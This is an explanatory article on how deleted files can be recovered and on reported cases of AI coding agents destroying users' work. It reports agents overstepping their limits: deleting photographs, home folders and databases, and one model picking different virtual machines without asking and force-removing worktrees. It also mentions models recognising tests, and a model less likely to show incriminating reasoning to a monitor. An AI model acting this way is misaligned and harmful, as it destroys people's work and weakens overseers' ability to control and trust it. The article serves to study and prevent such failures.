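A server usually has no desktop and nobody using a file manager, so nothing normally sends deleted files to a trash folder. An administrator could install a trash command, but the files would pile up in a folder nobody looks at.

Companies that host data sometimes delay deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Railway, the company's hosting provider, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups. It later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The change suggests that the delay hadn't covered every way of deleting data, just as the desktop trash doesn't catch files deleted with `rm`.

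A container is an isolated environment with its own files, and developers often discard it when a task is finished. If an agent inside a container moves a file to the trash, the file normally goes to a folder in the container rather than to the user's own trash, and it disappears when someone removes the container.

Docker's sandboxes, which are small virtual machines, work similarly. The agent's home folder is the project folder, and it can't see the user's real home folder, so the command from the Reddit report would delete only the project. Docker argues that the user can then delete the sandbox and restore the project from its source repository. That would restore only the files already saved there, so Ana would lose anything she had written since.

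A trashed file can also be hard to find when the agent and the user have separate accounts. Each account on a Windows PC has its own Recycle Bin on each drive, as ElevenForum notes, and Linux desktops also give each user a separate trash. If an agent with its own account trashes Ana's draft, the draft goes into the agent's trash. Ana would look in hers, find nothing, and might give up on a file she could still get back. Many coding agents run under the user's own account, so any files they do trash end up where the user would look.

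### Folders that sync with a cloud service

iCloud Drive, OneDrive and Google Drive can keep a folder on the computer matched with a copy on the company's servers. When a file disappears from the folder, the sync software removes it from the server copy and from the user's other devices. It makes no difference whether the user dragged the file to the trash or an agent ran `rm`. A second laptop with the same synced folder is therefore little protection, because the file will soon vanish from there as well.

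The service itself, however, normally keeps the deleted file for a time:

| Service | How long it keeps a deleted file |
|---|---|
| iCloud Drive | 30 days |
| OneDrive, personal account | 30 days |
| OneDrive, work or school account | 93 days, unless an administrator changes it |
| Google Drive | 30 days |

A file deleted with `rm` from a synced folder skips the computer's trash but may still be recoverable from the sync service's online trash. The sync software must have uploaded the file before the deletion, and the user must notice the loss before the service removes its copy. If the service keeps deleted files for 30 days and Ana's agent deletes a folder on March 4, the copy will be gone when she first looks for it in May. She can also lose the copy earlier by emptying the online trash.

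These periods apply to deleted files. If an agent overwrites `report.txt`, the name is still in the folder, so the service treats the change as an edit and doesn't put the old report in its trash. Recovering it depends on whether the service keeps earlier versions.

Windows can also remove a cloud file's contents from the disk without deleting the file. Since Windows 11 version 22H2, OneDrive files that nobody has opened for more than 30 days become online-only by default. Microsoft's Storage Sense page says that this doesn't permanently delete anything, and the user can download the contents again.

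### The Davidov photographs

In February 2026, the copy that iCloud keeps for 30 days apparently saved a family's photographs after an AI agent deleted them. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer tasks, to organize his wife's desktop. He described what happened in a post on X, which The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack* quotes at length.

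The agent asked Davidov for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of his wife's photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* gives the number as over 15,000, while Davidov wrote of "tens of thousands of files".

Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explains that its script ran `rm -rf` on the existing `photos` folder, which it had mistaken for a separate, empty one. Davidov wrote that the agent had been trying to rename something. One possible cause, which none of the reports mentions, is that Macs normally treat `Photos` and `photos` as the same name. A script that tried to create a new `Photos` folder and later removed it would then have deleted the original. Like Cursor's agent in the `rmdir` case, this agent meant to remove an empty folder.

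Davidov's approval covered temporary files, not the photographs. The reports don't show whether Cowork asked again before running the script.

He then looked for the photographs in every place he could think of:

- The Trash didn't have them, because the agent had deleted them from the command line.
- iCloud Drive no longer showed them, because it had already synced the new arrangement of folders.
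- His wife didn't use Time Machine, Apple's backup program.
- Disk recovery tools found nothing.

Davidov called Apple, which pointed him to an iCloud feature that retrieves files removed from iCloud Drive within the past 30 days. He wrote that he was watching the files load. In a later post quoted by Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, he said his years of paying for iCloud had been worthwhile. It is unclear from the reports whether every photograph came back.

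The agent might have had trouble using the Trash even if it had tried. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) says that Cowork runs a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the script ran there, a trash command might have put the photographs in a folder inside the virtual machine, where Davidov's wife would never have looked.

Almost all the evidence for the story comes from Davidov's posts and screenshot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which dates the incident to February 7, describes it as an allegation and lists one news report. NDTV's *एक क्लिक और मिट गई जिंदगी भर की यादें*, a Hindi article that reproduces the start of his post, says NDTV has not confirmed it. His account is plausible because each failed search is what one would expect after `rm -rf` in a synced folder.

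Davidov seems to have called Apple soon after the deletion, and if it happened on February 7, iCloud's 30-day recovery period gave him until about March 9. Docker writes that he recovered the photographs only because this period "happened to still be in effect", but he was luckier that the folder was in iCloud Drive at all and that the agent told him about its mistake. He wrote in a follow-up post that it would have been "brutal to not know and let the recovery option expire". Without being told, someone who opens a photo folder only a few times a year could easily have missed the deadline.

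In a similar case on November 4 of that year, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent admitting to "carelessness". Baude recovered the files from the version history kept by Dropbox, another sync service, which Cross says Claude could not reach. An agent that could sign in to the user's cloud account might be able to delete those copies too.

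## What backups, version control and agent undo can restore

Davidov and Baude recovered their files because a sync service had kept copies. Anyone whose file never reached the trash needs something similar, either a copy from before the loss or remains that are still on the disk. How much comes back depends on the method and sometimes on how the file was lost:

| | After `rm` deletes the file | After `mv` replaces it | After `>` or `truncate` empties it |
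|---|---|---|---|
| **Git** | Last staged or committed version | The same | The same |
| **Snapshot or backup** | Version in the latest copy | The same | The same |
| **Agent checkpoint, editing tools only** | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| **Agent checkpoint, whole project** | Version in the checkpoint | The same | The same |
| **Recovery software** | Sometimes the old contents | Sometimes the old contents | Less often |

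### Git

Git saves a project's history in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project. It saves a file's contents when the user stages the file with `git add`, and a commit then makes the staged versions part of the history. Git doesn't save anything the user writes between these steps.

Suppose Ana keeps three files in her thesis folder:

- `ch1.txt`, which she has committed and not changed since.
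- `ch2.txt`, which she committed yesterday. She added two pages this morning but hasn't staged them.
- `notes.txt`, which she has never added to Git. Git calls such a file untracked.

An agent runs `rm ch1.txt ch2.txt notes.txt`, and Ana tries to get the chapters back:

```
git restore ch1.txt ch2.txt
```

The first chapter comes back complete, but the second comes back as it was yesterday, without the two new pages. If she tries `git restore notes.txt`, the command fails because Git isn't tracking that file. If she had run `git add .` just before the accident, she could have restored all three files in full, even without a commit.

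After the deletion, `git status` lists both chapters as deleted but omits the notes, because Git has no record of them. An agent that checks for damage with this command would miss the only file that Git can't restore at all.

`git restore` works the same way if the agent has overwritten or emptied a chapter, but `git status` then labels the file "modified", as it would after an ordinary edit. If the agent commits the damaged chapter, Ana has to restore it from an earlier commit. If the good version was staged but never committed, staging the damaged one replaces it. The good contents stay in `.git` without a file name, and `git fsck --lost-found` can find them until Git's clean-up removes them, by default after about two weeks.

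Many projects also have a `.gitignore` file, which lists files for Git to leave out. These are often build files that a program can recreate, but they can also include local databases, large datasets and files that hold passwords. `git add .` skips them, so Git normally has no copy.

Git's own commands can destroy work too. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, and `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders. Neither uses the trash. `git restore` overwrites the current version of a file, which is how _Z11 lost uncommitted work while repairing the Antigravity damage. Copying the whole project to another folder before restoring anything guards against this kind of loss.

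Deleting the `.git` folder leaves the current files but removes all the local history, including any commits that Ana hasn't sent to another computer. `rm -rf thesis` removes both the files and the history. If she uses a hosting service such as GitHub, she can download the project again, but only up to the last commit she sent there.

### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot records a whole file system at one moment, including the files that Git doesn't track. APFS, the Mac's file system, can make one almost instantly, as can Btrfs and ZFS, which are used mostly on Linux and servers. At first, the snapshot and the live files share stored data. When Ana changes a chapter, the system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot. This method, called copy-on-write, preserves the old chapter whether she edits, deletes, replaces or empties the live one.

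Windows has a related feature called shadow copies. After a snapshot, Windows saves the old data from each part of the disk before changing it for the first time. Users can look for earlier versions of a file under "Previous Versions" in its properties. On a home PC, Windows makes shadow copies mainly when it creates a restore point, for example before an update, so the latest one may be weeks old.

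Btrfs and ZFS need a person or program to schedule their snapshots. ZFS snapshots are always read-only. Btrfs snapshots are writable unless the user asks for read-only ones, and they look like ordinary folders, so a careless `rm -rf` can delete files from the snapshots along with the live files.

A snapshot on the same disk is no help if the disk breaks, so a backup program copies the files to another device. Apple's Time Machine makes hourly copies on a backup disk and also keeps snapshots on the Mac for about a day, which helps someone who has left the backup disk at home.

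Ana can lose at most the work she has done since the last good copy. If her computer makes a snapshot every hour on the hour and an agent deletes her thesis folder at 14:50, she loses up to 50 minutes of changes. A file she created at 14:10 is gone. If the computer makes a copy every *T* hours, she loses at most *T* hours of changes, and *T*/2 on average if the accident is equally likely at any time. For a daily backup, the average is 12 hours.

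These figures assume that she notices the problem before the backup program removes the copy she needs. Time Machine keeps hourly backups for a day, daily ones for a month and weekly ones after that, as long as there is space. Suppose a faulty move replaces `report.txt` in March and Ana doesn't open the file until May. Every backup made after the move contains the wrong report, and the last good one could be almost a week older than the move. Because clobbering is easy to miss, a long backup history matters as much as frequent backups.

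### What agent checkpoints include

Many coding agents have their own undo feature, which saves copies of project files, called checkpoints, so that the user can return to an earlier state. Some save the whole project, while others save only the files that the model changes with its editing tools. Agents usually delete and move files through the shell, so the second kind can miss those changes.

The following comparison draws on documentation from Anthropic for Claude Code, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, and the pages that Cursor, GitHub and Cline publish for their own agents:

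| Agent | When it saves a checkpoint | Does undo cover shell commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | No |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved editing tool runs, if the user has turned checkpoints on | Only if an earlier checkpoint has the file |
| Cursor (July 2025) | Automatically, for the agent's changes | The documentation doesn't say |
| GitHub Copilot CLI (June 2026) | At each prompt, in a Git project | Yes |
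| Cline | After each tool use, including commands | Yes |

Anthropic says of Claude Code, "Checkpointing does not track files modified by bash commands." This limit is easiest to miss when a session includes both edits made with the Edit tool and changes made through bash. Suppose Ana asks Claude Code to revise `ch1.txt` and get rid of `ch2.txt`, and it edits the first with its Edit tool and deletes the second with `rm`. If she then chooses to restore the code from the rewind menu, `ch1.txt` returns to its earlier state, but `ch2.txt` is still missing.

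If `rm` had made the only change, the menu would have offered to restore only the conversation, which would at least have been a clue. Claude Code might have had an older copy of `ch2.txt` if it had edited the file earlier in the session, but users can't count on this.

Rewinding in Claude Code usually doesn't restore edits made by a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of a task. It also skips files that are symbolic links or have a second name (a hard link), and warns how many files it skipped without listing their names. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last one. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

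Gemini CLI's `/restore` command returns the entire project to a checkpoint that the software saved in a separate Git repository before an editing tool ran. Google's page lists `write_file` and `replace` as examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint and doesn't mention shell commands. Tabnine, whose agent has a very similar feature, says that shell commands don't trigger one. Tabnine's version also needs Git on the computer. If Git is missing, it saves nothing and doesn't warn the user.

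Whether a file can be restored can therefore depend on the order of events. If Gemini CLI edits `ch1.txt` at 15:00 and deletes `ch2.txt` with a shell command at 15:10, the checkpoint from 15:00 should still contain `ch2.txt`. If the deletion comes first, there may be no checkpoint to restore. Shell commands moved Gupta's files, so the moves wouldn't have triggered a checkpoint, and this kind of checkpoint is off by default.

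According to Google's *Rewind*, the second feature, `/rewind`, reverses only changes made by the AI's edit tools, not manual edits or "changes triggered by the shell tool". A user who knows that `/restore` returns the whole project to an earlier state might wrongly expect the same from `/rewind`.

Cursor's documentation from July 2025 says that checkpoints "track only Agent changes (not manual edits)". This doesn't make clear whether they cover files deleted by shell commands that the agent runs. They may not, since the staff member's answer in the `rmdir` case was that Cursor's list of deleted files left out anything the agent had deleted through the shell. Cursor also cleans up checkpoints automatically and advises users to keep permanent history in Git.

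### How Codex lost its undo feature

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, once had an undo feature based on "ghost commits", Git commits that recorded the project without appearing in its history. According to *feat: git tooling for undo*, an early code change for the feature, restoring a ghost commit brought back tracked files and any ignored files that the software had deliberately included. It left other untracked and ignored files alone, so it had the same gap as Ana's use of Git.

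The `/undo` command could itself discard changes the user had staged until a developer fixed the fault in December 2025, according to the history preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. A later change, *chore: un-ship undo*, turned the feature off by default and disabled the command. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* still listed undo as "stable; off by default". At the end of that month, the developers removed ghost commits and left only a message that undo is unavailable.

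Someone who read the April documentation and turned the setting on could easily have believed that Codex was saving copies. The only reliable way to test an undo feature is to have the agent delete an unimportant file with `rm` and then try to restore it.

### When undo covers too much

A checkpoint of the whole project can restore a file that the agent deleted through the shell, but going back to the checkpoint can destroy newer work. GitHub warns that rewinding Copilot CLI undoes every change made since the chosen prompt, including the user's own edits. Rewinding also deletes any file created since then, whether or not Git tracks it.

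Suppose Copilot CLI deletes `ch2.txt` at 10:05, and Ana then writes `interview.txt` in the same folder. At 11:00 she notices the missing chapter and rewinds to the prompt from 10:00. This restores the chapter but deletes the interview, and GitHub warns that "Rewinding cannot be undone." Before rewinding, she should copy the interview to a folder outside the project.

Cline saves a checkpoint of the project after every tool use, so a user can go back a single step instead of a whole prompt. The checkpoint doesn't contain the user's other files, which a shell command can also delete. Cline's documentation is therefore too optimistic about shell commands when it suggests that with checkpoints, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". The worst accidents in the previous sections involved whole drives, a home folder and a collection of family photographs.

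Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes an agent called Hermes, which can save the project before destructive operations, including `rm`, `mv` and `>` redirections. Its developers turned this off by default in version 2 because the copies take up a fair amount of space over time and most users never restore one. That is reasonable for most sessions, but users who leave it off have no checkpoint to restore in the rare session that goes wrong.

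*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that combines both designs. A log stores each file's contents before an editing tool changes it, which makes small corrections quick. Because the log doesn't record changes made outside the agent's tools, OpenDev also saves the project to a separate Git repository at each step that modifies files. It uses `git add .`, which normally skips files listed in `.gitignore`, so a local database listed there could still be missing from both.

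### Labeling commands that have no undo

*L3M* (2026), a research system for running agents, classifies each tool by how completely the software can reverse its effects. It counts file tools as reversible because it saves a file's old contents in Git's storage before they write to it. It groups all the changes from one turn so the user can undo them together. L3M labels shell commands that run without a sandbox "wild" and offers no undo for them.

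A tool that can perform several kinds of actions gets the rating of the least reversible one. This is a sensible rule for the shell, where one command might list a folder and the next might delete it. The rating keeps the software from offering an undo it can't perform, but it doesn't prevent a deletion.

Other researchers have tried to reverse an agent's actions one by one. *POLAR* (2026) summarizes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them.

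POLAR also gives the standard definition from automated planning research, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. A move that overwrites a file is reversible only if a copy of the overwritten file survives, so an undo system based on compensating actions has to save that file before the command runs.

### File systems that hold back an agent's changes

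Another approach is to put the safeguard in the file system, below the shell and the editing tools, where it applies to every program the agent runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a design that shows the agent an ordinary folder but holds back its changes until the user approves them. ("YOLO" is slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.)

One of its examples includes a truncation, a deletion and several moves. The folder `a` contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

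1. The agent empties `x` and writes new text to it. The system puts the new text in a separate staged file and leaves the real `x` alone.
2. The agent deletes `y`. The system records the deletion, but the real file stays on the disk.
3. The agent moves `x` to the name `y`. In the agent's view, `y` now contains the new text.
4. The agent creates a folder `c` and moves `a` into it under the name `b`. The system records the new location without copying the contents.

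The agent now sees `y` and `z` in the folder `c/b`, while the user's disk still has the original `x`, `y` and `z` in `a`. If the user rejects the changes, the system discards its records and the staged text. The agent can't approve or reject its own changes.

When the user approves the changes, the system applies them to the real files, including the deletions. The user can review the whole result beforehand instead of guessing what a command will do, but approving a long list without reading it is no safer than clicking through confirmation prompts. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, renaming either one directly would overwrite the other, so the system first gives them temporary names.

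*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) applies copy-on-write to a related problem, in which several agents try different solutions to the same task. Its file system, BranchFS, gives each attempt its own view of the project. The first successful attempt becomes the new version, and the system invalidates the others. In preliminary tests, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds and committing a small change took less than a millisecond.

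These times are negligible next to the seconds a model may take to write a command, so the delay is no reason to go without such protection. The time to create a branch doesn't grow with the project's size, but the commit figure applies only to small changes. BranchFS runs without administrator rights. The paper also proposes a new Linux system call to manage the programs in each branch.

*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains why Git is a poor basis for this kind of isolation. Some agents work in a Git "worktree", a second copy of the project's files. Creating one duplicates even the files the agent will never change, and Git handles large or binary files badly. TimeTravelContainer instead shares each file between attempts and makes a private copy only when an attempt writes to it. If the file system can't share parts of a file, that first write copies the whole file, which could take a while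 for a large database.

Restoring the files may not be enough if a program is still running. Suppose a database program has loaded a table into memory, and the user then returns the files on disk to an earlier state. The program still has the newer table and may write it back. *DeltaBox* (2026) therefore saves and restores the memory of running programs along with the files. It is designed to do this in milliseconds because an agent may need a checkpoint after almost every action. Ordinary Git and Time Machine restore only files.

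### Recovery software

If nobody saved a copy, the old contents may still be on the disk. Before trying recovery software, a Linux user should check whether a program still has the deleted file open. When Ana deleted both names of `refs.db`, her reference manager could still read it. Linux lists a running program's open files under `/proc`, and she could copy the contents from there to a new file. This also works after `mv` replaces a file, but not after `>` overwrites it, because `>` empties the same file the program has open.

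Recovery software usually tries two methods:

- It looks for leftover records of the deleted file. On NTFS, the usual Windows file system, a deleted file's record often survives until Windows reuses it, with the file's name and location on the disk. On ext4, common on Linux, deletion normally erases the list of locations, which makes recovery harder.
- It scans the free space for patterns that mark the start of known file types. A JPEG photograph, for instance, always begins with the same few bytes. This method loses file names and folders, and it often fails if the file was stored in several pieces. Plain text has no such marker, so Ana's photographs would be easier to find than her chapters.

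Both methods work only if nothing has overwritten the old contents. Anyone who hopes to recover a file should stop using the drive immediately and install the recovery software on another one, because even downloading the software to the same drive could overwrite the file.

Replacing a file with `mv` leaves the old contents in free space, just as `rm` does. `cp` and `>` are riskier, because they free the old space and then immediately write new data, which may go into the same place. A program that writes directly over a file's existing data is worse still, because on an ordinary hard disk, recovery software can then read only the new data.

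Solid-state drives (SSDs) have made recovery much less likely, even when nothing has overwritten the file. An SSD must erase a section of memory before writing to it again, and it works faster if it can do this in advance. The operating system therefore sends a TRIM command to identify the parts of the drive that no longer contain files. The drive then usually returns zeros for those parts, even if it hasn't physically erased them yet, so recovery software can't read the deleted data.

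Windows and macOS normally send TRIM soon after a deletion on an internal SSD. Many Linux systems send it once a week, which can leave a few days for recovery. Some USB sticks, memory cards and older external drives don't support TRIM, so deleted photographs may last longer on a camera's card than on a laptop. A snapshot also keeps the old contents recoverable while it exists, because the system still treats them as in use and doesn't send TRIM for them.

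TRIM could explain why disk recovery tools found none of Davidov's photographs and why Tassos couldn't salvage most of his media files, but the reports don't include the type of drive involved in either case.

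## Do agents mistake permanent deletion for something undoable?

Backups and undo features can limit the damage from a bad command, but they don't explain why an agent ran it. One possible explanation is false reversibility, in which the agent takes too little care because it treats a permanent loss as something the user can undo. The argument for it has five steps:

1. People mostly delete files on a desktop or in an app, where a trash folder catches them, so they write about deletion as a minor matter.
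2. Language models learn from text that mixes this kind of deletion with deletion in the shell, often in the same words.
3. Coding agents delete files through the shell, which doesn't use the trash.
4. An agent's level of care depends on what "delete", "move" or "clean up" usually means in the text it learned from, rather than on what the command does.
5. The agent therefore takes less care than the command requires.

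Steps 1 and 3 are fairly safe. Step 2 is true but also supports the opposite conclusion, because the same text includes many warnings about `rm -rf`. Most current models would probably answer correctly if asked whether `rm` uses the trash. The argument therefore depends on step 4, whether a model uses this knowledge when it acts.

Agents could also delete files carelessly because of a habit learned from scripts and tutorials. These often contain lines such as `rm -rf build` with no check beforehand, because the author knows that a program can recreate the folder. A model could learn to skip the check without mistaking the deletion for something undoable.

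Agents seem more likely to think they can undo an overwrite than an `rm`, partly because developers themselves describe edits as reversible. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reproduces safety instructions that let the model "freely take local, reversible actions like editing files". The model must ask before deleting files, running `rm -rf` or overwriting uncommitted changes, but the list of destructive operations omits `mv`, which can also overwrite files. Calling edits reversible is reasonable for OpenDev's editing tools, because the software logs a file's old contents first. A model that assumed the same of `sed -i` or `>` could destroy a file whose contents were never logged.

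### Four errors that look alike

When an agent destroys a file, it may have been wrong about something other than recovery:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong belief about recovery** | The agent treats a permanent loss as undoable | It runs `rm notes.txt` as if the file would go to the trash |
| **Wrong belief about the disk** | The agent is mistaken about what exists or what a folder contains | It deletes a full folder that it takes for an empty one |
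| **Wrong target** | The command acts on a different path from the intended one | Faulty quotation marks turn a project folder into the top of the drive |
| **Disregard** | The agent has the right information and goes ahead anyway | It deletes the only copy of a file to finish the task |

Here, an agent "believes" that a folder is empty if its commands make sense only for an empty folder. This use of the word doesn't imply anything about a model's inner life.

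### Sorting the reported incidents

In most cases where an agent lost a drive or home folder, it deleted the wrong target. This happened in both of Cursor's `rmdir` accidents, the two Antigravity drive deletions, and the Claude Code command that ended in `~/`.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caused more of these accidents in July 2026. About a week after the model's release, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to it-daily's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*. Techzine wrote that developers had also lost entire production databases.

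Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports and found that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks risky commands. The model tried to point `HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder.

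The statement doesn't include the command, but two lines like these would have that effect:

```
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the program `run-tests`. The second line uses the usual value, so `rm` deletes the user's home folder instead of the temporary one. An agent could make this mistake even if it knew that `rm` is permanent, because it would be trying to delete the temporary folder, which nobody needed.

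The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode.

A wrong belief about the disk explains the Davidov case, in which the agent apparently mistook a full `photos` folder for an empty one. It also explains the Gemini CLI incident, where the agent was wrong about the location of the new folder. It explains the Antigravity rewrite less well, because that agent misunderstood the order in which Python would run its line of code, and so processed files that were already empty.

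Two user reports listed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* come closer to false reversibility. In one, a user asked Claude to remove a folder only if it was empty. Claude deleted it with files inside that were, according to the entry, "unique, not duplicates". If Claude thought copies existed elsewhere, it was wrong about what was on the disk and therefore about whether the files could be recovered. In the other, Claude deleted 11 hours of output from an object-detection program without permission, then restarted the job while the user was asleep. Claude may have considered the output replaceable, perhaps correctly, but replacing it would take another 11 hours of computing. Neither case involves a mistaken belief about the trash.

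The clearest example of disregard is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A user at the company had authorized the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find their names, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them, and force-removed Git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone.

The agent had the correct names but used different ones, so the mistake was not a quoting or path error. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, but the force option overrides this. The agent may therefore have received a warning about the loss, unless it used that option from the start.

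Other reports either don't fit any of the four errors or lack the detail to place them. In one case from the same list of user reports, Claude repeatedly took ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete, so it misunderstood what the user wanted. On Codex's public issue tracker, lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* blames GPT-6 Sol for wrecking the software that starts and manages a Linux server's services. The headline doesn't explain why the agent took the destructive steps.

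### What the incidents can't settle

None of these cases includes a record of an agent relying on the trash, and most of the damage can be explained by agents choosing the wrong target or having wrong beliefs about the disk. This suggests that mistaking permanent deletion for something undoable is not a common direct cause.

But mistaking deletion for something undoable could still contribute to those errors by making the agent less likely to check. People tend to double-check a path when they know a deletion is permanent. An agent that treated deletion as a minor matter might skip this step and act on a faulty path. Cursor's agent had another reason not to check, because it thought the folder was empty, so we can't tell from the incident whether it also thought the deletion could be undone.

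Counting public reports also wouldn't show how often each error occurs, because the reports are a skewed sample and can overlap. An agent that deletes the wrong target can erase a whole drive, which makes news, while one that wrongly believes a file can be recovered might destroy only an old draft. If it overwrites the draft, the user may never notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists two entries about Claude deleting a home folder during a clean-up, and both may describe the Reddit user's accident from December 2025.

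As in the Gemini CLI case, an agent's apology is weak evidence, because "carelessness" or "gross incompetence" could describe any of the four errors. Sottiaux may have had better evidence, such as logs, for saying "honest mistake", but the quoted statement doesn't describe any.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions in its reasoning more explicitly than GPT-5.5 had, which made them easier for a second model to detect. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean Sol deleted more. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A log that doesn't mention recovery would be weak evidence in any case, because the model might not have considered whether the files could be recovered.

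### OpenAI's scores for preserving a user's work

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, because the tester knows what was on the disk and can repeat the task. OpenAI has published the longest series of results. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI therefore built a test of whether a model preserves such edits while it works. In the July 2026 version, the testers add the user's changes and data to the project in ways meant to make the model err.

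| Model | Avoids destroying the user's work | Also completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Not given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
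| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The first three scores come from a copy of OpenAI's table by OwnYourAI. The rest are in OpenAI's own system cards.

The second column of scores matters because an agent that does nothing never overwrites anything. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished the task and preserved the user's work at a rate of 0.44, even though Sol had a lower avoidance score.

OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. The drop in score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 might reflect the missing instructions as much as any change in the model.

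A high avoidance score also doesn't guarantee care in a related task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the simulated user's work:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undoes its own changes perfectly** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| **Preserves the user's work** | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

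GPT-5.3-Codex had the best avoidance score of these three models but did worst here on both measures. It had apparently learned to leave unexpected edits alone, but not to tell its own work from the user's. Confusing the two is a mistake about the disk, and it could happen whether or not the user had a backup.

OpenAI's newest figures, from September 2026, are for GPT-6 Astra. The testers gave the models ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items in realistic workplace applications, including email, project management and sales software. Every task had a safe solution. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4% for Terra and Luna, and 0.0% for Astra. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate was 0.0% for all four models.

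These results are encouraging, but we can infer little from them about deletion in the shell. Office applications often have their own trash or version history, and OpenAI doesn't separate recoverable deletions from permanent ones. The results also don't show whether the policy corrected the models' beliefs about recovery or only made them ask.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with simulated tool responses. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's. This category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data, so the totals don't show how many responses involved deletion.

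Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it recognized a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better on the tasks in which neither model showed such signs. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags on ordinary tasks. The objection is fair for alignment as a whole, but a lower count is still useful evidence about ordinary coding work.

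### Anthropic's results

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took "reckless and destructive actions" substantially less often than Opus 4.7. An outside summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, *Claude Code*, describes a more detailed experiment. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions that contained a destructive action and had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview continue them from an earlier point. Another model then judged whether the new action was destructive.

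Opus 4.6 acted destructively in about 40% of continuations of its own sessions, and Mythos Preview in about 15%. Elsewhere, the same summary gives ranges of 40–48% and 18–25%, so the figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain, but both sets of figures show a large improvement. The rates in everyday use should be much lower because Anthropic chose sessions that had already gone wrong.

The experiment has the advantage that both models face the same situation, but its score combines different errors. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the summary, Anthropic uses "reckless" for ignoring safety constraints that are either explicit or common sense. The term covers an agent that knowingly disregards a constraint, and it may also cover one that would have respected the constraint if it had known that the loss was permanent.

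### Other benchmarks

Some tests measure whether an agent refuses a harmful request. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example from the benchmark RedCode-Exec, in which an agent deletes `/etc/passwd`, a file that Linux needs for user accounts. The task required the deletion, and the agent might have complied whether or not it thought the file could be recovered, so this kind of test can't show which it believed.

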